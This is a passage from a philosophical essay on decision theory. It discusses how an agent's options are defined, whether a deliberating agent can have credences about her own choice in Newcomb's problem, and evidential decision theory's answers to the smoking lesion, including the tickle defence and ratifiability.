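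The combinations exclude one another, and there is only one way to list them. How finely they divide depends on the agent's control. If she can't choose between moving her hand six micrometres and seven, these don't count as different movements. She gets a new set of options as soon as she can change any part of what she is doing. The number of options is enormous, since even setting off for Damascus with the left foot is a different option from setting off with the right. Koon accepts this and points out that decisions would multiply in the same way if we described them fully.

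However, I don't know which muscles I use when I reach for a box, so Schwarz's objection to giving the marksman the option "set my joints in configuration V" applies here too. Koon allows further constraints, and suggests that an agent's evidence should support the belief that she can perform the option. That doesn't help much, because the marksman may have excellent evidence that he can adopt a certain configuration and still have no idea how to pick it out.

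### Decisions and counterfactuals

Mullen instead makes the agent's options depend on her perspective and gives up the requirement that she can do all of them.

He also replaces belief with certainty, as Schwarz's Modal Certainty does. Even a 1% chance that a lever will jam is a reason to prefer another lever with the same payout, and the expected utility of "pull the lever" ignores it. (Hedden himself later dropped the Belief requirement. As Koon explains, someone who believes that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon, but isn't certain, would be at fault for staying off it.)

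An agent can be certain and wrong, even about her decisions. A smoker may be certain that he can decide to quit when his addiction prevents it. Mullen therefore changes decision theory to recommend that the agent do *as much as she can* of her best option. He treats deciding as part of trying, and trying as part of acting. Suppose Barry is certain that he can pull any one of three levers, and the first pays most, but a demon would strike him down just before he succeeded in pulling it. Then Barry ought to try to pull the first lever. If he can't even decide to pull it, there is nothing he ought to do.

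This keeps "ought" within the agent's powers, but it handles Koon's imp less well. If the man is certain that he can decide to invest, and the imp would block that decision, there is nothing he ought to do. Mullen provisionally adds that an agent ought not to take an option that is worse than another. That rules out the woodchipper, but it also rules out the lottery tickets, so it gives the man no reason to prefer the tickets to the woodchipper.

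A different problem arises when the agent doubts that she can make a decision. Brenda, another hiker at a creek, slightly prefers crossing to going home. She thinks it 50% likely that a being called Black will strike her down just as she is about to decide to cross. She should go home, but "decide to cross" scores higher because Black has left her alone in every world where she makes that decision. Mullen calls this the "missing option puzzle". It arises under both evidential and causal decision theory, since neither treats being struck down as a possible outcome of deciding.

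Leaving crossing off Brenda's list of options doesn't account for Cathy, who is in the same position but wants to continue so badly that the risk is worth taking. Cathy ought to take the risk, so she must have a relevant option, and Brenda must have it too, because a stronger desire to finish a hike can't create an option. The puzzle also doesn't need a supernatural being. Someone who is afraid of water may doubt that she can bring herself to decide to wade in, and Pollock made the same point about his own version.

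Mullen's candidate for the missing option is the counterfactual "if Brenda were able to decide to ford the creek, she would decide to ford it". This can be true in a world where Black strikes her down. If crossing is worth 10, going home 8 and being struck down −1,000, and half of Brenda's credence in the counterfactual goes to worlds where Black intervenes, then the counterfactual's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −495, which is lower than the 8 for going home.

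His full list therefore contains every decision the agent is certain she can make, plus a counterfactual of this kind for each decision she is unsure about. The drawback is that some options are no longer things one does. It is hard to see what Brenda would do to make the counterfactual true, beyond being disposed to decide to cross. Mullen accepts that such an option isn't "action-like", and relies on the idea that choosing an option just means making a proposition true.

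### Jeffrey's probabilities

Mullen and Hedden both look for a proposition that describes the agent's choice. Jeffrey instead treats a choice as a kind of gamble, an idea that Schwarz traces to Jeffrey's work on perception. On the standard account of learning, an agent becomes certain of a proposition and conditions on it. But looking up at a cloudy sky doesn't make me *certain* that it is cloudy, and I would struggle to find a proposition that captures exactly what I have seen.

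Jeffrey's solution was to let experience change credences directly, without making anything certain. Take a set of propositions X₁, …, Xₙ, exactly one of which is true, and suppose that experience gives them new credences x₁, …, xₙ. The new credence in any other proposition A is then

P_new(A) = x₁ × P(A given X₁) + … + xₙ × P(A given Xₙ).

This rule, *Jeffrey conditionalization*, is now standard in the theory of rational belief. Few people remember that Jeffrey applied the same idea to choice. The propositions X₁, …, Xₙ then describe what the agent might end up doing, and her new credences in them are the gamble. When she conditions on an act in the ordinary way, one of these credences is 1 and the rest are 0.

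Schwarz illustrates his complaint that Jeffrey doesn't say where the probabilities come from with a robot that can send a command to move left. The command fails if a wall is in the way and works half the time if the floor is slippery. If the robot gives credence 0.7 to a clear path and a dry floor, 0.2 to a clear path and a slippery floor, and 0.1 to a wall, its option is to move left with probability 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8 and stay put with probability 0.2. If it then learns that the floor is probably slippery, and its credences become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the same command gives it only a 0.5 probability of moving.

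The calculation is easy for someone who knows how the robot works. But the robot has to know which gamble each command represents, and its designers can't give it a fixed formula for this. They would have to foresee everything that might interfere with its wheels, and the robot couldn't revise the formula when it was wrong.

### Commands that acquire a meaning

Schwarz's own solution, in *The Mystery of Agency*, starts with the commands. Schwarz imagines a robot whose central processor controls its limbs by sending current along wires. The designers give it a label for each signal it can send. Choosing the label X, for example, normally sends current to the left arm. But in the robot's beliefs, X is logically independent of every description of the world, so it means neither "I raise my left arm" nor "I send current down this wire".

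At first the robot doesn't know what choosing X will do, but it can find out by trial and error. It chooses X and sees its left arm go up; later it chooses X beside a wall, and the arm presses against the wall. It comes to have a high credence that the arm will rise given X and a clear space, and a low one given X and a wall. X has no meaning for the robot beyond these conditional credences, which it can revise whenever the evidence changes. They also supply Jeffrey's missing probabilities, since conditioning on X yields the right gamble over ordinary movements.

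Schwarz thinks all rational choice works roughly like this. Each inner state that controls an agent's behaviour has a corresponding "virtual" option proposition. When she chooses, she becomes certain of that proposition, but not that her arm will rise or of anything else about the world. The marksman can have thousands of these options without being able to describe them. If someone offers him a prize for adopting configuration V, he isn't irrational for failing to win it, because he doesn't know which option would produce V.

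We can still write "take one box" in a decision table. When the chance of failure matters, "try to take one box" is better, and Schwarz treats this as shorthand for choosing whichever command the agent expects will lead to taking one box.

Demons remain a problem because they may prevent the robot from choosing X at all. If a demon only blocks the signal after the robot has chosen X, the robot can treat him as another obstacle, like the wall. Schwarz sets aside cases where the demon prevents the choice itself and restricts decision theory to agents who have full control over their decisions. He admits that he may also have to exclude agents who merely suspect that they lack control, which would include Brenda. In defence, he points out that if such an agent were told to *try* to choose X, she might wonder whether the demon would prevent the trying, and so on without end. This is a fair reply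 about demons, but it is less convincing about a hiker who is afraid of water. Mullen can at least use his counterfactual to give her some advice, though he needs a strange kind of option to do so.

### Where the list comes from

These accounts disagree about how much an agent has to find out before she can choose. On Hedden's view, an agent who knows her own mind is in a position to know her options. On Koon's view, her options depend on her body and surroundings, so she has to discover them and may be wrong about them until she acts. Mullen's agent can identify her options from what she is certain of, but may learn how much of the best option she can complete only by acting. Schwarz's robot starts with all its commands and has to learn what they do, but Schwarz says that knowledge of which commands are available "comes for free".

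None of this explains why a person considers some alternatives and never thinks of others. *Options as mentalia*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology in Utrecht, addresses this question by identifying options with mental representations: an agent's options are the courses of behaviour she represents to herself and takes to be feasible for her. It argues against the view, common among economists, that options are whatever alternatives exist in the world. On that view, someone choosing where to have dinner has every restaurant in town as an option, including those she has never heard of. One could filter out the unknown restaurants, but filtering can't account for a painter deciding what to paint, because she is choosing among things she has imagined.

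Such a list is finite because the agent has to generate every option on it and has a limited capacity to do so. An option can be missing for two reasons. A student might never think of becoming a doctor because she doesn't know enough to imagine it, or she might imagine it but assume it isn't feasible for someone like her. More information would help in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

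The view that options are mental representations is plausible as a description of how people deliberate, but it would be a poor guide to which options an agent *ought* to compare. If someone had thought of only one plan, and it was terrible, she would be choosing her best option by carrying it out. Selling the unknown contents of the boxes to a bystander would have been an option for the reader of Gardner's column who thought of it, but not for anyone who hadn't. On Koon's view, anyone who could move their lips to make the offer had that option, whether or not they had thought of it.

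## Whether a predicted choice is still open to the agent

In the table of four possible worlds, the predictor is wrong in W2 (one box, found empty) and W3 (both boxes, with the million inside). If the predictor is right 99% of the time, each of these worlds has a credence of 0.005. If the agent is certain that the predictor never errs, both credences fall to zero, and she divides all her credence between taking one box for $1,000,000 and taking both for $1,000.

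Whether the agent could still take both boxes depends on what "could" means. If the predictor cannot be wrong and forecast yesterday that she would take only one, taking both can seem no longer open to her.

### Three senses of "can"

In one sense, people can do only what is compatible with all the facts. If the facts include the forecast and the predictor's infallibility, the agent can perform only the act he forecast. But a fallible predictor has the same effect whenever he is right, since "he forecast one-boxing and got it right this time" also rules out two-boxing. Schwarz mentions a related sense in which determinism implies that people can do only what they actually do, but sets it aside as irrelevant to decision theory. If the agent's only option were the act she was going to perform anyway, she would have nothing to compare it with.

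"Can" may instead mean that what the agent does depends on her reasons, as it does for Schwarz's hiker at the junction. An infallible predictor doesn't take this control away, because the agent would still choose differently if she had suitably different beliefs or desires. Schwarz points out that artificial intelligence researchers routinely use decision theory while assuming that an artificial agent's architecture and inputs make its actions predictable. Kant similarly says, in a passage that Rabinowicz quotes in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, that we could still call a man free even if we could predict his conduct as surely as an eclipse.

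An act can also be open as far as the agent knows, meaning she isn't certain that she won't perform it. While she doesn't know the prediction, both acts are open in this sense too. Suppose a friend looks inside the opaque box and tells her it is full. If she completely trusts both the friend and the predictor, she must be certain that she will take one box. (An agent that could prove what it was going to do would be in a similar position.) Two-boxing is no longer open as far as she knows, although nothing prevents her from doing it and it seems to pay $1,000 more. *Decision and foreknowledge*, a paper about choosing when one already knows the consequences, quotes David Lewis's remark that such decisions are "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

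If determinism is true, the past and the laws of nature together settle every choice in advance. Fusco (2023) treats laws as a kind of predictor. Some philosophers deny that an agent facing a bet on what the laws determine can see herself as free. McNamara assumes that she can.

Schwarz's Ability condition uses the sense of "can" that concerns the agent's reasons, so both acts remain options even if the predictor is infallible. According to the philosopher Isaac Levi, an option must also be open as far as the agent knows.

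### Deliberation and prediction

Levi and the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn go further and hold that while an agent is deliberating, she can't coherently have any credence about which act she will choose. Levi's slogan for this is "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz distinguishes this thesis from a weaker one, which says only that she can't have a credence of 0 or 1. Only the weaker thesis allows the 0.5 that the four-world table gives to each act.

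Their thesis applies only to the choice that the agent is making now. She may have credences about her future choices, and other people may have credences about this one. She may also have conditional credences, such as 0.99 that the box is full given that she one-boxes. But the thesis affects her credence in anything that is probabilistically dependent on her act. Rabinowicz gives a formula for this, which for one-boxing becomes

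P(one box) = [P(full) − P(full given two boxes)] / [P(full given one box) − P(full given two boxes)].

If her credence that the box is full is 0.5, her credence that she will take one box is (0.5 − 0.01) / (0.99 − 0.01) = 0.5. So if she knows how accurate the predictor is, she can't have a credence that the box is full without also having one that she will take one box. If Levi and Spohn are right, she has to give up both credences, even though the box has been either full or empty since yesterday.

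Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, counts consequences of this kind against the thesis. The thesis implies that if he has a twin who faces the same decision, and he expects them to choose alike, he can't have a credence about his twin's choice either. He also imagines knowing a great deal about some agent, forming credences about what that agent will do, and then discovering that he is that agent. It would be odd if the credences suddenly vanished.

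### Betting on one's own choice

One of Spohn's arguments starts from the traditional link between credence and betting. Someone whose credence in rain is 0.7 should be equally willing to buy or sell, for 70 cents, a bet that pays $1 if it rains, so the ratio of the price to the payout measures the credence. Spohn argues that bets on one's own current choice have no ratio that measures a credence in this way.

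Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red, and the difference is worth $4 to her. Someone offers her a bet that costs $10 and pays $15 if she orders red. She can make $5 by taking the bet and ordering red, which more than makes up for the worse wine. If the bet instead costs $4 and pays $6, the ratio of cost to payout is the same, but she would gain only $2, so she should turn it down and order white. Her willingness to bet depends on how much she can gain, and doesn't measure how likely she thought she was to order red.

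Rabinowicz objects that this assumes she is certain she will order red if she takes the bet. Deciding to bet on an act isn't the same as deciding to perform it, and she may doubt that she will follow through. The argument doesn't need this certainty if the offer makes her more likely to order red, because her betting would then not measure the credence she had before the offer. But a bet on what she will order next week could also change what she orders, and Levi allows credences about future choices.

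One could avoid this by supposing that she will forget the bet as soon as she makes it. That works if the dinner is next week, but not if she is choosing the bet and the wine at the same moment. Rabinowicz therefore concedes that people have no ordinary betting rates for their current options. He concludes that credences aren't always betting rates, because a credence measures how strongly someone believes something. Hájek gives an example that involves no choice between options. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars from a bet on it.

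Rabinowicz also describes an arrangement that would reveal the missing credence. The agent agrees to buy or sell a bet on her act, as the other party demands, and has no idea which it will be. She therefore gains no extra motive for or against the act. If she judges the agreement by its worst expected result, she will accept it only when the price divided by the payout equals her credence. At any other price, either buying or selling would have a negative expected value. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, so this isn't a practical way to measure credences. It does show that credences can have some connection to betting.

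Levi's own argument combines betting with his view of options:

1. If an agent is certain that she won't perform an act, it isn't an option for her.
2. If she has credences about her acts, her betting behaviour will show that her credence in any act that isn't rational is 0.
3. So only rational acts would be options.
4. The principles of rational choice would then never rule out any of her options, which would make them pointless.
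5. So she has no credences about her acts.

To support step 2, Levi considers a bet on the better act that costs as much as it pays. Performing the act and taking the bet is as good as performing the act alone, so he infers that the agent would pay the full price, which corresponds to a credence of 1. Rabinowicz replies that she may be willing to take the bet together with the act, but not the bet by itself. Similarly, a driver behind a slow car may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he shouldn't accelerate if he isn't sure that he will swerve.

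Hájek also objects that a rational agent needn't be certain that she will choose rationally. Even if she is, she may not yet have worked out which choice is rational, and until then the other options remain possible as far as she knows. He also rejects the view of options in step 1, because when he is certain that he will choose the red wine, he is still able to choose the white. Levi might answer that an agent can't be doing something wrong by leaving an option off her list merely because she is sure she won't take it. But an agent who is certain that she will choose badly still has a better act within her power. Levi defended his thesis against Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, where he acknowledged that one can coherently reject his assumption that the principles of choice must sometimes rule something out.

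### Whether such credences do any work

Spohn also has a simpler argument, and Rabinowicz reports that Spohn thinks it explains why the thesis is so intuitive. An agent chooses the act she likes best, however probable it is. If credences about acts play no part in choosing, there is no reason to suppose she has them.

In a 2002 passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), the philosopher James Joyce agreed that it is fallacious to reason "I am likely to do this, so I should." But he thinks a theory can avoid the fallacy by leaving an act's probability out of the calculation of expected utility, without denying that the agent has a credence about the act.

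Rabinowicz adds that even a useless credence may be harmless. If I had good evidence this morning about what I would order tonight, I still have that evidence when the waiter arrives, so I have no obvious reason to drop the credence. It may even be useful, because I can spend less time thinking about unattractive options that I am unlikely to choose. Hájek points out that credences have other uses, mainly representing uncertainty, and someone who is still deliberating is uncertain about what she will do.

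Joyce's own view gives these credences a larger role. He distinguishes an act from the decision to perform it, and thinks an agent who sees an act as under her control is certain that the decision would bring it about. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will decide on whichever act looks better, and she has made her decision when this confidence reaches certainty. Such a belief would normally be wishful thinking, but here it is self-fulfilling, because her growing confidence is itself evidence that she will make that decision. Joyce concludes that credences about decisions help cause acts but don't justify them. Since the agent is certain that each decision would lead to the corresponding act, she must have credences about her acts too.

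### Making up one's mind and predicting it

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend part of Levi's thesis. They first reply to Hájek's complaint that an agent's credences would have to disappear when she starts deliberating and come back when she stops. They imagine a detective who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. She found new evidence at lunch and is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is 75% confident now, but she hasn't yet arrived at a new figure. Anyone who takes time to revise their beliefs will have gaps like this.

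This shows that the gaps are not unusual, but it doesn't explain why deliberation should produce them. To explain that, Liu and Price draw on the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you consider whether it is raining, rather than examining your mind for signs of the belief. Similarly, you normally answer the question "What am I going to do?" by considering what to do. Liu and Price imagine the owner of a bed and breakfast asking a guest whether he will have toast, and also whether he *expects* to order toast today. While the guest is deciding, he can only answer the second question by returning to the first. An assistant on his phone could predict the answer from his past orders, but it couldn't make the decision for him.

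In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price argue that Joyce is closer to Levi than he thinks. In 2007, Joyce wrote that a deliberating agent may ignore any evidence about what she is likely to do. For example, an agent in Newcomb's problem who knows that nine in ten people like her take one box needn't be 90% confident that she will. Joyce calls her changing state of mind a belief, whereas Levi and the philosopher Frank Ramsey would say she is forming an intention. Liu and Price think this difference is mostly verbal.

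They also doubt that self-fulfilling beliefs explain why she may ignore the evidence. If a coin has "The result is heads" written on one side and "The result is tails" on the other, whichever sentence lands face up will be true, but we can still have evidence beforehand about which it will be. On their account, she may ignore the evidence because an agent who is deciding what to do has stopped treating her choice as something to predict.

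This is a good reason not to let a forecast of one's own choice settle the choice, but a weaker reason to deny that the agent has a credence about it. Liu and Price accept that whether the agent has one depends on what "credence" and "agent" mean. Vavova, commenting on Hájek, describes the thesis as a rule against taking predictions of one's own choice into account while deliberating. An agent could follow that rule and still have the credences.

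### Jeffrey's doubt and Joyce's reply

Jeffrey came to think that Newcomb problems aren't really decisions, partly because they specify too many conditional probabilities. He also argues in *Decision* that in a real decision, the agent's credences about the world change only because her credences about her acts change. She treats an act as promoting a result only if her credence in the result given the act, and her credence in it given that she doesn't perform the act, both stay constant while she deliberates.

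His main example comes from the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested in the 1950s that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Suppose a smoker's credence that she has the bad form of the gene is 0.3. With the bad form, the probability of smoking is 0.9 and the probability of cancer is 0.2. With the good form, they are 0.5 and 0.01. Given either form, smoking does not change the probability of cancer. Her credence that she will keep smoking is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. Her credence in cancer is about 0.093 given that she continues and 0.025 given that she quits, because smoking is evidence of the bad gene.

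With the utilities Jeffrey chooses, quitting is 1.8 better than continuing. But continuing would be 4.2 better if she were certain that she had the bad gene, and 4.96 better if she were certain that she had the good one. Her credence that she will continue changes only with her credence about the gene, so it must stay between 0.5 and 0.9. She therefore can't become certain of either act, and Jeffrey concludes that neither is an option for her. She is trying to find out what her genes have already committed her to. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, reports that by 2004 Jeffrey no longer regarded Newcomb's problem as a genuine decision problem, and compared such problems to Escher's staircase, the drawing of stairs that seem to climb forever.

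Joyce replied in 2007 that a deliberating agent can create new evidence about what she will do. Her beliefs about her immediate acts are closely tied to the causes of those acts, so deciding to quit gives her evidence that she will quit, and this can outweigh everything she knew about the gene. The limits of 0.5 and 0.9 apply to someone predicting her behaviour from her genes, but she needn't accept them once she has made up her mind. Joyce therefore holds that Newcomb problems are genuine decisions and counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

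The reply seems right about whether the agent can choose, but the predictor creates another problem for Jeffrey. If the agent's credence in a full box stays at 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing while she decides, Jeffrey's test implies that she treats one-boxing as promoting a full box. Yet she also believes that she cannot now affect what the predictor did yesterday. Someone who accepts that she has a real choice must either reject the test or explain how she can hold both views.

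### The credences in the four-world table

Levi and Spohn hold that an agent who is still deliberating can't have the credences in the four-world table, though an observer could, or the agent herself before she began deliberating. Hájek and Rabinowicz think she can have them while she deliberates. Hájek thinks that someone who has to turn left or right in a maze might reasonably start with a credence of 0.5 in each, though an agent who knows that most people like her take one box might start with a higher credence in taking one box. On Joyce's view, 0.5 is at most a temporary credence, which will move towards 0 or 1 as she decides.

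How much this matters depends on the decision theory. Let x be her credence that she will take one box. Evidential decision theory uses her credence in a full box *given* one-boxing, which is 0.99x / x. The x cancels, so the result is 0.99 whether x is 0.5 or 0.9. Functional decision theory doesn't use x here either, because the likely contents of the box are calculated from the supposed output.

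Causal decision theory uses the agent's unconditional credence in a full box, which is 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), where x is her credence that she will one-box. This is 0.5 if x is 0.5, and 0.892 if x is 0.9. Joyce is right that x doesn't appear in the formula for expected utility, but in this problem it determines the credence in a full box, which does. Hájek points out that causal decision theory seems to need credences about acts whenever the agent thinks her acts are correlated with what she can't influence. In Newcomb's problem, these credences change the expected utilities but not the ranking, since two-boxing is always $1,000 better on this calculation. They can affect the ranking in problems where neither act dominates, including those where leaning towards an act makes it look worse.

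Some theories require agents to have credences about their own acts. In Hájek's account of Skyrms's model, deliberation consists of repeatedly raising one's credence in the acts that look better than one's current mixture of inclinations. Game theorists also use such credences, for example when they assume that every player knows the probability that each player, including themselves, will make a slip.

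Even evidential decision theory has trouble if x is 0. An agent who is certain that she will take both boxes can't calculate her credence in a full box given one-boxing, because 0.99x / x becomes 0 / 0. Jeffrey's theory, on its usual reading, then assigns no value to the act she has ruled out, although she could still perform it. Hájek prefers to solve this by treating conditional credences as basic instead of defining them as ratios. The agent could then be 99% confident that the box is full given that she takes only that one, even while certain that she will take both.

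## Supposing an act as evidence

In evidential decision theory (EDT), one supposes an act by conditioning on it, so an act is worth as much as the news that one will perform it. Jeffrey set out the theory in *The Logic of Decision* (1965).

### The value of the news

The value of an act A is

V(A) = P(S₁ given A) × U(A and S₁) + … + P(Sₙ given A) × U(A and Sₙ),

where S₁, …, Sₙ are the states. In the four-world table, the probability of a full box is 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. So:

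- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Using "full" and "empty" as the states gives the same result as using "right" and "wrong", because the same worlds enter the sum with the same weights. Joyce's encyclopedia article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* lists this as one of the ways Jeffrey's theory departs from Savage's. An evidentialist, unlike a two-boxer who relies on dominance, therefore never has to defend a choice of states.

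The predictor needn't be anywhere near 99% accurate. If he is right with probability R about one-boxers and two-boxers alike, one-boxing has the higher value when

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000,

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. Jeffrey gives a more general version in *Decision*: one-boxing wins whenever a full box is more than 0.001 likelier given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks he was wrong about that, and points out that the argument from average returns applies as well at 51% as at 95%.

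This calculation doesn't determine what the agent would have found if she had chosen differently. An agent in W1 can apply EDT without knowing whether two-boxing would have put her in W3 or W4, because EDT uses only credences that she already has.

EDT does, however, need a proposition to condition on, with a credence above 0, so Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for an agent who is already certain that she will take both boxes. That isn't far-fetched. Suppose she knows that she will end up choosing whatever has the highest expected utility with the contents of the box held fixed. Only two-boxing can meet that description, so, as Skyrms shows, she must give one-boxing a credence of 0 from the start. EDT then has no value for one-boxing, so it can't disagree with CDT about her case. (A program that can prove it won't perform some act faces a similar problem.)

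### The smoking lesion

Critics of EDT usually cite the *smoking lesion* problem, a medical case with the same structure as Nozick's scholar and Jeffrey's smoker. In this problem, smoking and lung cancer are correlated only because a lesion causes both. Sjölander notes that statisticians call this confounding. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer, and 1% of people without it do. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and avoiding cancer $1,000,000. Suppose also that her credence that she has the lesion is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she refrains.

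| | With the lesion | Without the lesion | Value under EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | $11,000 | $991,000 | $207,000 |
| Refrain | $10,000 | $990,000 | $794,000 |

Smoking is $1,000 better in both columns, but it is bad news, so EDT appears to imply that she should give it up. Nearly everyone thinks she should smoke, since refraining would do nothing for her health. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in his 2014 book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, agrees, but he denies that EDT implies otherwise.

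### The tickle defence

His reason is the *tickle defence*, which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. Eells argued that a hidden cause can affect a deliberate choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) states the argument with a proposition T that describes those beliefs and desires. If the agent knows her own mind, then P(T) = 1, and given T, her act is no further evidence about the cause.

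The figures above could arise from a craving. Suppose half of all people crave cigarettes, and 90% of them have the lesion, compared with 10% of everyone else. Seven in eight people with the craving smoke, as do one in eight without it. Then 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. But an agent who notices that she has the craving should already be 90% confident that she has the lesion, and refraining doesn't change this. Refraining is now worth $108,000 and smoking $109,000. If she notices that she has no craving, refraining is worth $892,000 and smoking $893,000. Either way, she should smoke according to EDT, because once she knows whether she has the craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion.

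Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor bases the prediction on motives that the agent can recognise in herself. Once she has recognised them, her credence that the box is full is some fixed q, whichever act she supposes. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so Eells's evidentialist takes both boxes. Ahmed does not draw this conclusion, because he takes Newcomb's problem to require that the agent has no evidence that sets her apart from others who face it.

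But people don't always know what they want. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a discussion of Ahmed's book, points out that an agent can reliably maximise expected utility without knowing her utilities. It describes a gene that causes both cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that people with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. The agent doesn't have the gene, but doesn't know this. She slightly prefers to smoke, but cares much more about avoiding cancer. If she refrains, she can be confident that she is safe, so under EDT she should refrain, even though she gains nothing by it.

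Ahmed suggests that deliberating would reveal the desire, because an agent who decides to smoke becomes confident that she will. But while she is only fairly confident, smoking is still bad news. Once she is certain, smoking is no longer news, but her credence that she will refrain is 0, so refraining has no value to compare with that of smoking.

The lesion might also affect something other than desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested a version in which it affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's option is then only to *try* to smoke, and trying is no evidence of the lesion. This reply seems right. Schwarz makes the same change, from acting to trying, in the rows of a decision table when an act might fail.

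It is harder to deal with a lesion that affects which decision theory people follow. Ahmed calls this absurd, because a lesion that causes smoking must also cause it in people who have never heard of the correlation, and their decision theory makes no difference to whether they smoke. Eells thought that a common cause couldn't influence which rule a *rational* person uses. Neal answers both by imagining a population in which everyone knows about the lesion and wants to smoke. Smokers and non-smokers can then differ only in how they reason. The agent can't tell from a craving whether she has the lesion, so EDT seems to tell her to refrain after all. In response to Eells, Neal also observes that the debate over Newcomb's problem has shown that careful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades.

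Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, accepts all of Eells's claims about self-knowledge but still gives a counterexample. A film-goer wants popcorn, but is nearly sure that it has sold out and has decided to stay in her seat. She believes that the cinema flashes the word "popcorn" on the screen, too briefly for anyone to notice, only when there is some to buy. She also believes that she will change her mind only if the signal works on her. Going to buy popcorn would therefore be an almost certain sign that there is some, so EDT recommends going. Monitoring her own inclinations makes matters worse, because the more she leans towards going, the surer she becomes that there is popcorn. By the end, her act is no longer evidence about the popcorn, as Eells predicted, but she is on her way to a counter that she had good reason to think was empty.

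An evidentialist could object that an inclination she has reached by calculation is no sign of a hidden message. But if she sees that, she should never have treated going as a sign of popcorn. The tickle defence works in Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion because one act dominates, and the dominant act must have the higher value once act and state are independent. In the popcorn case neither act dominates, so independence alone doesn't determine which act has the higher value.

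### Deciding and then doing

Jeffrey tried a different repair in the second edition of his book, in 1983. He separated the decision from the act and asked whether the agent would still favour the act once she was certain that she had decided on it. Write A* for the decision to do A. Then A is *ratifiable* if, for every alternative B,

V(A given A*) ≥ V(B given A*).

His slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen." The agent first rules out the acts that fail the test, then picks the best of the rest in the usual way.

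Suppose that the predictor forecasts decisions with 99% accuracy, and that the agent might, very rarely, decide on one thing and do another. The values in Newcomb's problem then depend on what she treats as settled when she supposes the act:

| Already settled | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Motives that make a full box 50% likely | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| A decision to take one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
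| A decision to take both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing passes the test, but one-boxing fails because an agent who has decided on one box would get $1,000 more if her hand slipped and she took both. To get this result, she has to hold her decision fixed and vary the act; separating decisions from acts isn't enough. If the rows of the payoff table were decisions, as Hedden recommends, deciding on one box would still be worth about $990,000 and deciding on both about $11,000.

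It also depends on the predictor having forecast the decision. If he forecast the movement of her hand, then even after she decided to take one box, slipping and taking both would be evidence of an empty box. The values would go back to $990,000 and $11,000, so one-boxing would be ratifiable and two-boxing would not. Jeffrey had assumed that knowing one's decision always removes the evidence that the act would otherwise provide. He gave up ratifiability as a solution to Newcomb problems after van Fraassen showed him a case where this assumption fails.

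In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. If both confess, each serves four years, and if neither does, each serves one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. Each is nearly certain that the other will make the same choice. On Jeffrey's assumption, a prisoner who has decided to confess expects that the other has confessed, so she would expect to serve ten years instead of four if she slipped and stayed silent. Confessing is therefore ratifiable, as Jeffrey wanted. But van Fraassen supposed that whatever made one prisoner slip would probably make the other slip too. A prisoner who has decided to confess would then expect to serve one year instead of four if she slipped, so silence is ratifiable and confessing is not. Jeffrey remained sure that confessing was right.

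Sobel finds this version far-fetched. A stroke might keep one prisoner from confessing, but both prisoners are unlikely to have strokes at the same time. He thinks the popcorn case is a more natural example. If the film-goer has firmly decided to stay but finds herself walking to the lobby anyway, the signal on the screen is the most likely explanation. So staying isn't ratifiable, although it is the sensible thing to do.

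Skyrms gives a numerical example of the same problem. A "nice demon" has predicted which of two acts the agent will perform, and if it was right, it rewards her with 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. She is certain that it was right, and 90% confident that it predicted the first act. EDT values the acts at 1 and 2, so it favors the second. With the prediction held fixed, they are worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, which favors the first. Ratifiability can't settle the disagreement, because each act looks best once she has chosen it. Skyrms also proved that if the agent's credences are coherent and the probabilities of the states given the acts change continuously, no model of deliberation, however detailed, can guarantee that the two ways of valuing acts will agree by the time she decides.

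Ratifiability survived in other uses. According to Joyce, many causal decision theorists adopted it, and the idea is built into the notion of equilibrium in game theory. Jeffrey himself later argued that Newcomb problems aren't decisions at all.

### A predictor who uses statistics

One way to defend EDT is to doubt that anyone could rationally have the credences in the four-world table. In 2018 the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez challenged people who think that Newcomb's problem counts against EDT. He asked them to describe a decision problem in full, and to explain how and why a rational agent would come to have the conditional probabilities it requires. Neal took up the challenge in August 2026.

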